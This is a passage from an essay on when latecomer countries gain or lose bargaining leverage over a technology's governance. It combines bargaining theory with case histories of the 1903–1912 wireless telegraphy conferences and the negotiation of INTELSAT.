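# When Latecomers to a Technology Gain or Lose Leverage over Its Governance

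## What leverage latecomers can have

In technology policy, a latecomer is a country or group of countries that adopts a technology after others have developed it and begun to set its rules. The leader is the country or firm that controls the technology when bargaining starts. A handful of states and companies built radio, satellites, patented medicines, the internet and artificial intelligence, and other governments then had to negotiate with them. Some of those governments did well and others did badly, partly because of how late they started bargaining, though starting late does not always hurt.

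Governance here means the arrangements that determine who may use a technology, on what conditions, and who can change those conditions. It includes technical standards, which let one maker's equipment work with another's; the prices users pay and whether suppliers may refuse them; ownership of networks, factories and patents; voting rights in the organisations that run shared systems; and domestic law. A country can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might have cheap service but no vote, or pass strict laws while depending entirely on foreign equipment.

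Leverage is the ability to obtain better terms because the other side would lose something if the talks failed. A small country with the only good site for a ground station may therefore have more leverage than a large country whose business the leader can easily replace. A party's outside option is what it gets if it walks away from the deal. A bargaining window is the period in which a latecomer can obtain terms that it could not obtain later. Lock-in is a state in which switching to another supplier or rule is worse than putting up with bad terms. It is the most familiar way for a bargaining window to close, but a window can also close when the leader no longer needs the latecomer.

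### A bargain in numbers

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) follows the mathematician John Nash and the economist Thomas Schelling in describing a bargaining problem as a situation with several workable agreements, all of which the parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. Nash proposed that the parties should settle on the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options.

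Suppose a leader and a latecomer can make a deal worth 100. If talks fail, the leader can still make 40 by selling elsewhere, while the latecomer is left with an older technology worth 10. If the latecomer's share of the deal is *x*, it gains *x* − 10 and the leader gains (100 − *x*) − 40, or 60 − *x*. The product (*x* − 10)(60 − *x*) is largest halfway between 10 and 60, at *x* = 35. Giving each side its outside option and splitting the remaining 50 equally produces the same answer, with 10 + 25 = 35 for the latecomer and 40 + 25 = 65 for the leader.

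| Situation | Leader's outside option | Latecomer's outside option | Left to split | Latecomer gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 10 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| A rival supplier appears | 40 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| The latecomer faces switching costs | 40 | −10 | 70 | 25 | 75 |
| The leader needs the latecomer's market | 20 | 10 | 70 | 45 | 55 |

Under this rule, a party gains half a point for every point it adds to its own outside option or removes from the other side's. A latecomer therefore gains the same amount whether it raises its own option by 20 points by finding a rival supplier or lowers the leader's by 20 points by becoming a customer that is hard to replace. If it does both, so that its option is 30 and the leader's is 20, it gets 55, which is more than the leader gets. The −10 represents the outside option of a latecomer that already depends on the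 technology, since breaking off would leave it worse off than if it had never adopted.

The economist Rasmusen's intuition for why the parties should split the remainder evenly is that whoever has the bigger share loses more from a breakdown, and so has less reason to be tough. In the same model, a more risk-averse player ends up with less. A government that would be badly hurt by a failed negotiation should therefore expect to do worse than the table suggests.

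In some bargaining models, an outside option matters only above a threshold. If two equally patient parties trade offers, and delay is the only harm from disagreeing, they split the 100 evenly unless one has an outside option worth more than 50. A rival supplier worth 30 would then not help the latecomer, while one worth 55 would get it 55. The table also assumes that both sides know all the figures, but as Fearon points out, negotiators are usually unsure of each other's bottom line, which is why they bluff and hold out. The arithmetic is best read as a guide to the direction of an effect rather than its size.

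### Why arriving late can help

The classic argument that latecomers have advantages comes from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who studied how Germany, Russia and other countries industrialised after Britain. They could borrow technology that others had already paid to develop and prove, skip the designs that had failed, and build at the newest scale from the start. Gerschenkron was writing about growth and said little about negotiation, but the same advantages can give a country leverage, because one that can run and copy a proven technology has an alternative when a supplier asks too much.

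A latecomer has to work for that fallback, however. *Notas sobre os Determinantes Tecnológicos do Catching Up* (1997), a Brazilian study, draws on Gerschenkron for the point that the advantages of backwardness are not automatic, because the technology gap only makes catching up possible and the late country still has to build the capacity at home. Copying may not be enough either. According to *Innovation and catching-up* (Fagerberg and Godinho, 2003), the United States and Germany caught up with Britain by innovating, not just by imitating. A country that only buys the finished product can use the technology but gains very little bargaining power from it.

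The second reason to expect good terms is that the leader's bargaining position tends to weaken once it has sunk money in the host country. Raymond Vernon set out this model, the "obsolescing bargain", in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) calls it the best-known model of relations between multinational firms and host governments. Before it invests, the company can go anywhere, so the government has to attract it. Afterwards, the company cannot take its mine, refinery or telephone exchange home, and the government can impose more conditions. In the example above, sinking 30 that it cannot recover lowers the company's outside option from 40 to 10 and raises the host's share from 35 to 50.

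This mechanism works only if the investor has sunk money into something in the country, such as an exchange or a drug factory. If a company serves the country over a cable from computers at home, the government's only hold over it is the revenue. Host countries may also be competing for the same investor. Guzmán, in *Bilateral Investment Treaties*, uses this competition to explain why developing countries fought against a rule requiring full compensation for expropriated investors while rushing to sign treaties that gave investors much stronger protection than the old rule had. Each country gains by offering investors safer terms than its neighbours do, but developing countries as a group would probably do better if investors had to commit their money before the final terms were settled. Coordination among latecomers is therefore also a source of leverage, but a fragile one, because every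 member has a reason to defect.

Carlota Pérez, an economist of innovation, emphasizes the age of the technology. Pérez (2001), in *Technological change and opportunities for development as a moving target*, restates work done with Luc Soete in 1988 and divides a technology's life into four phases, from introduction to maturity. Newcomers face surmountable barriers in the first and last phases. Once a technology is mature, unskilled labour can do the routine work it requires, and firms in rich countries are willing to transfer it because their own markets are saturated. Pérez credits the early success of import substitution (replacing imported goods with local production) to this overlap between the firms' interests and the newcomers'. But mature technologies have little profit or room for improvement left, and Pérez considers it extremely unlikely that a country could catch up by relying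 on them alone.

The more promising time to enter is the very beginning of a technological revolution, when much of the knowledge sits in universities, the first investments are fairly small, and experience with the previous generation can even be a handicap because the old management methods no longer fit. In the middle phases, the leading firms accumulate patents and know-how, and newcomers find it hard to get in. If this is right, a latecomer's best moment comes when one generation of a technology gives way to the next and incumbents lose part of their head start. Only some countries can use that moment, since according to Pérez they must already have physical and technological infrastructure, social capabilities, and competent and demanding local customers. Malerba and Lee (2021), in *An evolutionary perspective on economic catch-up by latecomers*, are also cautious, describing catch-up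 as an uncertain process that nobody can plan in detail and that depends partly on outside events.

### Why it can hurt

Many technologies become more valuable to each user as more people adopt them. Economists call this increasing returns, and it gives whoever is ahead a growing advantage. W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) models how this happens. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Half the adopters prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks whichever option benefits them most at the time.

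Suppose some people value technology B 10 units more than A, and every extra user adds half a unit to a technology's payoff. They choose B as long as A leads by fewer than 20 users. Once A leads by more than 20, the extra users outweigh their preference, and everyone chooses A from then on. The order in which people arrive is like a series of coin tosses, so the lead shifts back and forth until it passes the limit on one side or the other, and chance determines which. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989), adds that the winner need not be the better technology, that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily dislodge it, and that people's expectations about later adopters can make the lock-in worse. The example shows why small subsidies fail. If A leads by 60 users, people who prefer B are 20 units better off with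 A, so a government would have to pay each of them more than 20 to choose B.

Arthur's model assumes that the technologies are open to all, and a footnote excludes patented and proprietary methods because their owners can manipulate the price. In most real bargains, leaders own some of the technology. An owner can sell cheaply while users are still choosing and charge more after they have settled in, which makes the latecomer's position worse than in Arthur's model, where the outcome depends on chance.

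The economic historian Paul David applied the same reasoning to the typewriter keyboard in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Three conditions sustain the old layout: the parts of the system (machines and trained typists) have to fit together, a common technique becomes cheaper as more people use it, and the investment is hard to reverse. New railway lines have likewise nearly always taken the track gauge of the lines they connect to, even where engineers would have favoured another. Critics reply that lock-in is an economic failure only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. That is a fair objection to some of the keyboard literature, but it weakens the argument about bargaining less. A country may be using the best system available and still get poor terms, because the supplier knows that the country cannot leave.

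Leaders can also deliberately close a latecomer's window of opportunity. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that countries join, and stay in, international arrangements that leave them worse off because of "go-it-alone power". Many of the countries that gain from an arrangement would still gain if the losers opted out, so refusing to join does not restore the old situation. Suppose a latecomer has 40 before the leaders build a common system among themselves, and will then have 10 if it stays outside or 35 if it joins. It will sensibly choose to join, even though it ends up worse off than before. Gruber's cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praises Gruber's insight into why states join such bodies but rejects his explanation for the growing number and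 strength of international institutions. Whether or not the larger theory holds, the mechanism works only if the leaders can do well without the latecomer. If the system is worth little to them without the missing members, their threat to go ahead is not credible.

A concession today can weaken a country in the next round of bargaining. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models two states that repeatedly divide territory under the threat of war. In each period, one state demands a division and the other accepts or fights. The territory a state holds today determines its odds in a war tomorrow. Neither state can bind itself not to ask for more later, but as long as the odds change smoothly with territory, the result is a series of small concessions rather than war.

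In a simple version of the model, all the territory together yields 1 per period, each period counts for 90% of the one before it, a war costs the weaker side 1, and each state's chance of winning equals its share of the land. Starting from an even split, the state that makes the demands can take one more percentage point every period, because each slice is too small to fight over. After forty periods it holds 90%. A war would then bring the other side no more than it costs, so the rest goes in one step. Fearon finds that the outcome depends heavily on how much extra territory adds to a state's strength. The concessions lead to a stable balance if it adds little, but the initially smaller state all but disappears if it adds a lot. If strength jumps suddenly, as when an army crosses a river, the weaker side may prefer to fight at once.

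The paper extends the logic to companies that bargain over market share, and it applies fairly well to a latecomer's dealings with a foreign supplier. If a latecomer accepts a foreign network on easy terms, the supplier keeps the operating skills and trained staff, and users get used to its system, which strengthens the supplier's position when they negotiate the next contract. A latecomer might therefore sensibly pay extra for local production or the right to connect a second supplier, since these improve its outside option in the next round.

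Even a government that knows all this may not know what to ask for. David Collingridge described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows its effects. By the time the effects are plain, the economy has grown around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Latecomers can partly avoid this problem by watching what happens in the leader's country before they adopt, but the leader is writing the rules in the meantime. A government that keeps watching after its own citizens have started using the technology leaves the rules to the leader while the technology becomes harder to change at home.

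### How rules change after the bargain

Some bargains create an organisation whose seats and votes can outlast the balance of power that produced them. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are still the main Allied powers of the Second World War. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20% of the UN's regular budget, while permanent members China and Russia paid 3.2% and 1.6%. These figures come from *Renegotiating the World Order* (Lipscy, 2017), a book about why some institutions adjust to rising members and others do not.

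The explanation is that members have more leverage over an institution when they can get what they want elsewhere. Governments, private donors and many international bodies can all provide development aid, so a dissatisfied member can credibly threaten to leave, and the institution has to adjust or lose relevance. In other fields, one universal body has strong advantages. Managing financial crises takes worldwide surveillance and a great deal of money at short notice, so members who dislike the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have nowhere comparable to go, and their complaints carry little weight. In the early 1980s, Japan demanded more votes and more staff posts at both the IMF and the World Bank, the development lender, and threatened to withhold money if it did not get them. It got its way much faster at the World Bank. Lipscy applies the same reasoning to other fields, including satellites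 (INTELSAT) and internet names (ICANN).

Leaving an institution is an unreliable way to change it, even for states that are able to leave. Brazil withdrew from the League of Nations after failing to get a permanent seat on its Council in 1926, and never came back. In 1984 the United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body, after a dispute over voting and budgets. American officials expected the threat of departure to speed up reform, but according to Lipscy, serious reform did not come until 1999.

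Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that national power was central to the governance of global communications. Countries often agree that they need common rules but disagree over which of several workable sets to adopt. Any of these would leave everyone better off than having no common rules, but each favours some countries over others, and power decides which is chosen. Krasner found no international regime for radio broadcasting or for photographing the earth from space, where power was lopsided and states did not share basic principles. Regimes did form for dividing up the radio spectrum and for telecommunications, because no state could settle those matters alone, and their rules changed as national power shifted.

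The two accounts overlap a good deal, but they differ on what happens when a country grows strong in a field with no alternatives. On Krasner's account the rules should shift in its favour, while Lipscy expects them to stay the same until the country has an alternative. Fearon objects to a different part of Krasner's argument, the distinction between cooperation as a problem of choosing one agreement and cooperation as a problem of stopping members from cheating. In Fearon's view, nearly every agreement involves both problems, and they interact. The longer an agreement will last, the easier it is to enforce, but the more reason members have to bargain hard over its terms at the start. A leader who expects the rules to last for decades has good reason to settle them early, while a latecomer has equally good reason to hold out if it can tolerate the delay.

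Which of these forces prevails depends on the particular bargain, and especially on its dates. The same questions apply to each bargain. What did the latecomer need from the leader, and how urgently? What did it hold that the leader would have missed, such as a market, a site, a factory, a rival supplier or a vote? When did people in the latecomer country begin to use the technology in earnest? When did the two sides fix the terms, and had use already spread by then? Did anyone change the terms later, and what made the other side agree?

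## Radio: connecting Marconi's network to its rivals

Wireless telegraphy carried Morse code through the air, and around 1900 its main practical use was reaching ships at sea, which no cable could do. Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor, founded a company in Britain in 1897 that expanded its network faster than anyone else. At an international conference in Berlin in August 1903, the Italian naval officer Luigi Solari credited Marconi with 45 ordinary coast stations, three very powerful ones and sets on 32 merchant ships, according to the minutes in *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903). The network was still small, but governments were already arguing over who would control it.

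Marconi's company leased sets to shipping lines and sent its own operators to run them. Waterbury (1903) reported in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* that customers who wanted to buy a set had to pay either a royalty for fourteen years on top of the price or a higher price that included the royalty. In 1901 the company also signed a contract with Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which ran signal stations for shipping around the world. Lloyd's agreed to use only Marconi equipment and to bar its stations from communicating with ships that carried any other kind.

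Marconi's company refused messages from rivals' sets, which made its early lead a reason to buy from it. The kind of lock-in Arthur modelled depends on an early lead attracting buyers in this way. If rival networks have to connect, a buyer can reach the same stations with any set and choose on price and quality. A shipowner in 1903 did not have that choice, because a working set from another maker might still get no answer from Lloyd's.

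Germany had its own equipment but far fewer coast stations. In 1903 its two main groups of makers merged into one firm, Telefunken, with the state's support. The usual story is that the dispute began in 1902, when Prince Henry, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a liner with a German set. According to Waterbury, an American delegate in Berlin, operators at a Marconi station near the Isle of Wight answered at first, then refused to take a message when they discovered whose apparatus was on board. The emperor then called a conference. The story may be true, but Germany had reason to act anyway, because no German manufacturer could sell many sets to ships if most coast stations would not answer them.

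### Berlin, 1903

Nine governments sent delegates. Germany proposed that coast stations should exchange messages with any ship, whatever its equipment, and that governments should license only operators who accepted this rule. It also wanted to exclude companies that refused rivals' messages in countries outside the treaty. The French delegate, Bordelongue, argued for settling the matter while few established interests would be affected: "The longer one waits the greater the risk of causing injury to those interests." The British and Italians replied that the technology was too young for firm rules. These arguments were the two halves of the dilemma that Collingridge would describe in 1980, and each side stressed the half that suited it.

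The British delegate, J. C. Lamb of the Post Office, also had a legal difficulty. The state's telegraph monopoly stopped at territorial waters, so a company could open a station for ships without permission, and the government would need a new law to restrain it. Lamb suggested compensating companies through a surtax of up to half the normal charge on messages from ships with rival sets. Bordelongue pointed out that Britain already required cable companies to carry everyone's messages as a condition of landing their cables.

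Italy had less freedom to act because it had signed a contract in February 1903 tying its stations to Marconi's system. The German invitation had arrived before the contract was final, and the Italians had added a clause allowing them to ask for changes, though only with Marconi's consent. Germany's early call for talks therefore won a small concession before the talks began.

The Germans made threats as well as arguments. One delegate warned that if the company kept refusing, states that rejected its monopoly would probably have to take "repressive measures". The chairman, Sydow, added that without an agreement no state would be obliged to stop powerful new stations from drowning out weaker ones nearby. His point was serious because radio waves cross borders, so Britain could not protect its service by staying away. It fits Krasner's account of why states agreed on rules for the radio spectrum.

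Seven delegations signed a nonbinding protocol that would have coast stations serve all ships. Britain and Italy attached reservations instead. The protocol left out messages between ships, which Germany and the United States thought impossible to police on the high seas.

### What Britain did in the interval

A full conference was due in 1904 but did not open until October 1906, because Britain and France asked for more time, war broke out between Russia and Japan, and Britain then asked for another delay (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*).

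Meanwhile, Britain accepted the principle of compulsory exchange and tried to limit the cost. A 1904 law gave the Post Office control over wireless stations, and that August the Post Office made a seven-year agreement with Marconi. Under its terms, if Britain signed a treaty that obliged the company to serve rival sets, the company could charge extra, and if the treaty ruled out the extra charge, the British state would pay it. Lykkebo's *Kampen om inter-kommunikation*, a study based on Danish and British archives, found that Lamb then wrote privately to the telegraph administrations of Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Portugal. His letters accepted compulsory exchange between ships and shore but asked the administrations to support a temporary higher rate when the sets were of different makes.

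Historians disagree about how far Britain backed Marconi. Some, including Daniel Headrick and Jill Hills, think it supported the company's monopoly because a national firm would give the empire secure communications. Elisabeth Bruton argues that the navy's wish to keep its messages secret explains British policy better. Lykkebo's letters also point to a financial motive, since the Post Office would have had to pay the company itself unless other countries agreed to the surtax. These explanations are compatible, and the financial one best accounts for the private letters.

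### Berlin, 1906

Twenty-seven states signed the 1906 convention, whose text is in the US Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907). Article 3 obliged coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system either used. The main technical objection to this rule was that different systems could not work together reliably. The Americans replied that their own navy was running eight systems at once on its ships and coast stations and was satisfied with the results.

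Britain lost the vote on Article 3, and its delegates hinted that they might leave. To keep them, the conference allowed any government to exempt particular coast stations, provided it opened other stations in the same area that would serve everyone. Eighteen states declared at once that they would not use the exemption. Italy signed on condition that it need not ratify until its Marconi contracts expired or the company agreed to an earlier date. The conference rejected Britain's proposed surtax by a wide margin, even though Britain had by then made it optional for each country.

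The Americans then proposed extending the duty to messages between ships, which they had opposed in 1903. Their grievances since then included the *Vaterland*, a steamer with a Marconi set that had refused information to an American government vessel searching for a derelict. Tower (1906), who headed the delegation, reported in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* that the chief British delegate had promised to "fight us tooth and nail". Britain offered to accept the rule only for messages about saving life and property, and the Americans turned this down. The conference put the clause into a separate agreement, which left Britain free to sign the main convention. Twenty-one states signed the separate agreement, but Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not.

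Germany lost one important vote, 13 to 12, when the conference struck out a clause in the German draft that would have barred governments from hiring any contractor that refused to connect with other systems. Under that clause, a company that wanted business in one treaty country would have had to open its stations everywhere.

Even without it, staying outside the convention was unattractive. The treaty took effect among the countries that ratified it, whether or not others did. Members could set their own terms for messages from outsiders' stations, and their coast stations could refuse to transmit to outsiders' ships. A large group of governments could now refuse to answer, as Marconi had. In Gruber's terms, the majority had gained go-it-alone power over the leader.

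### The company's objections and the delay in ratification

The company took its case to the US Senate in January 1908. John Griggs, its American president and a former Attorney General, argued that the treaty would take the company's property for others to use without adequate payment, and would reduce the value of patents the United States had itself granted. On this view, the treaty would force Marconi into a partnership in which it supplied all the inventions and capital and the German manufacturers supplied nothing. The company also complained that the permitted charges were too low to make a profit.

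The complaint about free use was weak. Ships with rival sets would pay for their messages, and, as the Germans had pointed out in 1903, more ships would mean more revenue for the coast stations. The treaty did not oblige Marconi to license its patents, and governments could let stations run additional equipment without publishing the details. The company's loss would be the advantage that its stations gave it in selling sets. Griggs had a stronger argument that the company had paid to build the network and its competitors would now share the benefit. Rivals might also be infringing its patents, and a lawyer for another American wireless firm thought Marconi had a strict legal right to refuse to deal with companies it believed were doing so. But refusing messages punished shipowners and passengers before any court had ruled on the patents.

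In Britain, a divided parliamentary committee recommended ratifying the treaty, and the government did so in 1908. The American company told the Senate that the committee had also favoured full compensation for any loss. Together with the 1904 agreement, this suggests that the British state paid much of the cost of opening the network, rather than the countries that had demanded it.

After the American delegates won the argument in Berlin, the treaty stalled in Washington. Marconi and a domestic rival, the National Electric Signaling Company, opposed it, while United Wireless supported it. According to Howeth, Republican senators did not want another quarrel with business in an election year. A trade journal reported that the senators would leave the treaty in committee while the navy watched how the companies behaved, and would bring it out if the companies refused distress calls.

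The Senate finally consented on 3 April 1912. A likely reason is that the next radio conference was due to open in London that June, and the 1906 convention gave seats and votes only to countries that had joined it. Popular accounts credit the sinking of the *Titanic*, which happened twelve days after the Senate consented. The disaster had more influence on the London conference and on the American radio law passed in August. The London convention, signed in July 1912, put the duty to exchange messages between ships into the main text, and Britain accepted it. By then little remained in dispute, because the company had dropped its refusal to connect in the years after 1906.

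### How weak was Germany?

Germany had fewer stations than Marconi, but its technology was hardly behind. The German physicist Heinrich Hertz had demonstrated the waves that wireless used, and Telefunken could supply a complete system, which Sweden's navy had adopted by 1903. The US Navy had tested several makes, found one of the German sets the best so far, and ordered 45 more. Marconi declined to take part in those trials. Germany therefore had a good alternative to Marconi, and other governments could use the same supplier if Marconi's terms were too harsh.

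Germany also controlled coastal sites that the company needed for its stations. The law in Germany, France, Austria and Russia gave the state control over wireless, and France had already confiscated a private station at Cape La Hague. German law allowed similar pressure. Two of the great German shipping lines carried Marconi sets, so a complete break would have lost the company customers as well as sites. Vernon's obsolescing bargain depends on fixed assets like these coast stations.

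These advantages would not have been enough without other governments' support. Britain already dominated the world's submarine cables, and few states wanted a British company to control wireless too. Their votes isolated Britain in 1903 and defeated the surtax in 1906, and the United States secured the clause on messages between ships. But Germany lost the vote on contractors because enough of the same governments still wanted to be able to hire Marconi.

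Germany was a latecomer to the network, but it had its own supplier, so its success is poor evidence of what a country without one could have achieved. Denmark was closer to that position. In 1906 its navy had a few sets, but its telegraph service had no wireless stations. Its telegraph director, Niels Meyer, answered Lamb's private letter by supporting the surtax and asking in return for British help in bringing the planned international radio bureau to Copenhagen. Lamb declined, and the bureau went to Bern.

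Denmark did get one thing it wanted, the deletion of the contractor clause. It was considering a wireless link to its North Atlantic possessions, and Marconi might have to build it. The vote was 13 to 12, so the clause would have survived if Denmark had voted the other way. The company later decided to connect with everyone, which made the clause irrelevant and gave Denmark access to an open network that larger countries had fought for.

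## Satellites: INTELSAT and the orbital positions

When governments began bargaining over communications satellites in the early 1960s, only the United States and the Soviet Union could put one into orbit. The Europeans who negotiated with the Americans in 1964 had no communications satellite and no rocket that could launch one, whereas Germany had entered the 1903 radio talks with its own radio industry.

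A communications satellite relays telephone calls and television between ground stations. The most useful place for it is the geostationary orbit, about 35,800 kilometres above the equator, where it circles the earth once a day and so stays over the same spot. In 1962 the US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company to represent the country in a worldwide system. Shifflet (1985), in *An Historical Analysis of the Relationship Between Comsat and INTELSAT*, argues that the American government expected Comsat to run that system indefinitely and expected to keep its own monopoly on the technology; both expectations proved wrong within twenty years.

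### The interim agreement of 1964

The first agreement, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (published by Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. It set up a joint venture, soon known as INTELSAT, whose members owned the satellites in proportion to what they paid. Their shares, called quotas, were based mainly on forecasts of 1968 long-distance telephone traffic.

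Each member's vote equalled its quota. Comsat had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Most decisions needed a simple majority, which Comsat had by itself. Important decisions, such as the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member held, or a total of 73.5. Comsat could therefore veto these decisions, and could pass them with the support of Britain and either France or West Germany.

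The fifteen European members together held 30.5%, so they could block an important decision if they all voted against it. But if the members were still deadlocked after sixty days over the design, budget, contracts or launch of the first satellites, the required margin fell to 8.5 points. Australia, Canada and Japan had a combined quota of exactly 8.5%, so they and Comsat could then overrule all the European members. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% in total, so new members alone could not push Comsat below about 50.6%.

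Comsat was also the manager, so it designed, bought and operated the satellites under the members' general direction. In return, the Europeans got a chance to learn the business. When bids were equally good, INTELSAT had to spread contracts among member countries roughly by quota, and members could use inventions made under those contracts in equipment for the system free of charge.

The agreement was explicitly temporary. It set specific dates for new terms, although people often describe it as requiring new talks after five years. The members had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report, and new terms were supposed to take effect by 1 January 1970. The report had to reflect all shades of opinion and consider replacing the interim arrangements with a permanent organisation that had its own general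 conference and international staff.

The clause had a serious weakness. The interim terms would stay in force until the members agreed on new ones, so if the talks failed, Comsat would keep its majority and its job as manager.

### The conference and the 1971 agreement

The Americans presented their first plan in October 1967, more than a year before the report was due. The United States Delegation's *Definitive Arrangements for INTELSAT* (1967) contains that plan and the position papers from February 1969, when the conference opened. The table compares both with the treaty text, INTELSAT (1971).

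| Issue | 1964 agreement | US position, 1967–1969 | 1971 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership shares | Fixed from traffic forecasts | Follow actual use | Follow actual use |
| Largest member's vote | No cap | At most 50% | At most 40% |
| Assembly of all members | None | Majority of members who also hold two-thirds of the investment | One vote per state, two-thirds majority |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat for the foreseeable future | Comsat until early 1979, then INTELSAT's own staff |
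| Regional satellites outside INTELSAT | Not mentioned | Only if the Europeans insisted, and subject to INTELSAT's approval | Allowed after consultation, with INTELSAT's findings only advisory |

Linking shares to use was an American idea, so it was hardly a concession. The United States did make concessions on the other four points. It also dropped its view that INTELSAT did not need legal personality, the power to own property and sign contracts in its own name. According to the State Department, other members wanted this partly because it would make the organisation feel less dependent on Comsat.

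The voting cap applied to the Board of Governors, which ran the system. If American use was 52%, the United States could cast only 40% of the votes, and the other governors would split the remaining 12 points equally. A measure could pass with the support of either four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their shares. Because of the second rule, the United States needed three allies to block a decision and could no longer veto one alone. Members had equal votes in the assembly, but its power was limited. It decided on treaty amendments and confirmed the choice of chief executive, but could only give its views on general policy.

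Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969 and chaired the conference, described the talks in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey, 1985). The first head of the delegation thought a single meeting would be enough, but the talks took 27 months. Membership grew from 69 to 79 in that time. The breakthrough came in May 1970, when Japan and Australia put together a package of compromises, and a smaller package settled the remaining points a year later. The treaty came into force on 12 February 1973.

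Washburn thought Comsat gave way because it saw that change was inevitable. More countries were building ground stations, and American use would grow more slowly than everyone else's combined. Comsat's chairman, James McCormack, seemed to take the result as a personal defeat. Washburn was recalling events from more than fourteen years earlier and was proud of the treaty, but the position papers confirm how far the Americans had moved.

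### What the Europeans had to bargain with

The Europeans' strongest asset was telephone traffic. An American satellite over the Atlantic was of little use unless European telephone authorities were willing to send calls through it. Europe held 30.5 of the 39 quota points outside the United States, which gives a rough idea of how much of the expected business depended on Europe. The agreement covered only the satellites and the equipment to control them, so governments kept control of the ground stations on their own soil. The telephone authorities could also use undersea cables, which Washburn described as strong competition for INTELSAT from the beginning.

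The Europeans also negotiated together, through a conference on satellite communications known by its French initials, CETS. CETS defined a regional system as one serving a compact area, and American officials saw this definition as a possible basis for compromise. Working together mattered because France and West Germany had only 12.2% between them in the interim organisation. That was too little to give Comsat the extra 12.5 points it needed, let alone to block Comsat.

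Finally, the Europeans might build their own satellites. According to the European Space Agency, Europe started much later than the United States, whose Early Bird satellite opened the first commercial service in 1965. But France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build a satellite called Symphonie, and in April 1970, a month before the breakthrough at the conference, European postal ministers called for a joint satellite programme. Washburn remembered France as the most difficult country throughout. The provision on regional systems took weeks to negotiate, and the Europeans got most of what they wanted.

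### Symphonie and the European rocket

The right to run a separate satellite was of little use to a country that could not launch one. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* identified catching up with American aerospace technology as a primary motive for the Symphonie project, and reported that each satellite could carry two television channels or several hundred telephone channels. The sponsors had hoped to use a European rocket but had to turn to NASA, the American space agency. Badenoch reports in *The unfinished Symphonie* that the launch contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use. The two satellites were launched from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975, and never competed with INTELSAT.

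American officials understood the value of controlling launches. An undated memo in the US National Archives warned that if the United States launched a Canadian satellite wholly independent of INTELSAT, there would be "no way to deny" the Europeans help with a regional system. The United States had therefore conceded the principle of regional systems in the treaty but kept control of the means of setting one up.

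This control gave the Europeans a reason to build their own rocket. Ministers from ten countries approved what became Ariane in Brussels on 31 July 1973, and ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* says the conditions on Symphonie prompted the project. The manufacturer's account is probably too simple, because Symphonie's sponsors had wanted a European rocket before NASA set its terms. Ariane's first name also described it as a "substitute launcher", which implies that it replaced an earlier project. The American terms probably strengthened the case for a European rocket rather than creating it.

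Ariane, created partly because of a restriction meant to protect INTELSAT, came too late to influence the 1971 treaty, but it ended Europe's dependence. NZPA-AP's *Shuttle 'unfair' to Europeans* reported that Ariane put an INTELSAT satellite into orbit in March 1984, its sixth success in eight missions. By then European officials were complaining that the United States was subsidising its space shuttle to compete with Ariane.

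### What the deadline was worth

The deadline set in 1964 arguably mattered because Comsat had no reason of its own to reopen terms that suited it so well. The deadline forced the Americans to put forward a plan, and it brought about the talks at a good time for the other members. Dozens of countries had joined since 1964, and although they held few votes in the interim organisation, each could send a delegation to the conference. In their 1969 position papers, the Americans were still asking for Comsat to stay on as manager for the foreseeable future, which counts against the view that the United States would have shared control anyway. That view rests on President Kennedy's wish for a system open to all countries, and Washburn saw the treaty as a natural result of that aim.

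The deadline would have helped latecomers more if the interim terms had expired with it. Instead, the new treaty took effect three years late, and Comsat's management contract ran until 1979, fifteen years after the first agreement. A deadline that only requires the parties to meet helps latecomers whose position is improving, as Europe's was, but it would have done little for a country with no traffic to withhold.

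The provision on regional systems later helped the Americans too. When US regulators approved private satellite systems in 1985, Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if INTELSAT objected, because the organisation's findings were only advisory. *Communication Breakdown* (Katkin, 2005) reports that by 2000 more than 200 commercial satellites were in geostationary orbit, and only 19 belonged to INTELSAT. Under Lipscy's theory, an organisation with so many competitors should adapt, unlike ICANN, which has no comparable rival in managing internet names. INTELSAT's adaptation went as far as privatisation, which Congress required in a law passed in 2000, and investors bought the satellites in 2005 for $5 billion. Many developing countries were alarmed, especially those with no other international carrier. They kept contracts protecting the most dependent countries and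 a small treaty organisation to oversee the service, but they lost their vote in running the system.

### The Bogotá Declaration

The geostationary orbit has limited room because satellites that are close together and use the same frequencies interfere with each other. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, generally protects whoever registers a satellite first, and later satellites have to fit around it. Zdravic (1991), in *The Legal Aspects of Access to the Geostationary Orbit*, notes that no country had ever been refused a place, though France, India and Mexico had had trouble fitting their satellites among existing ones.

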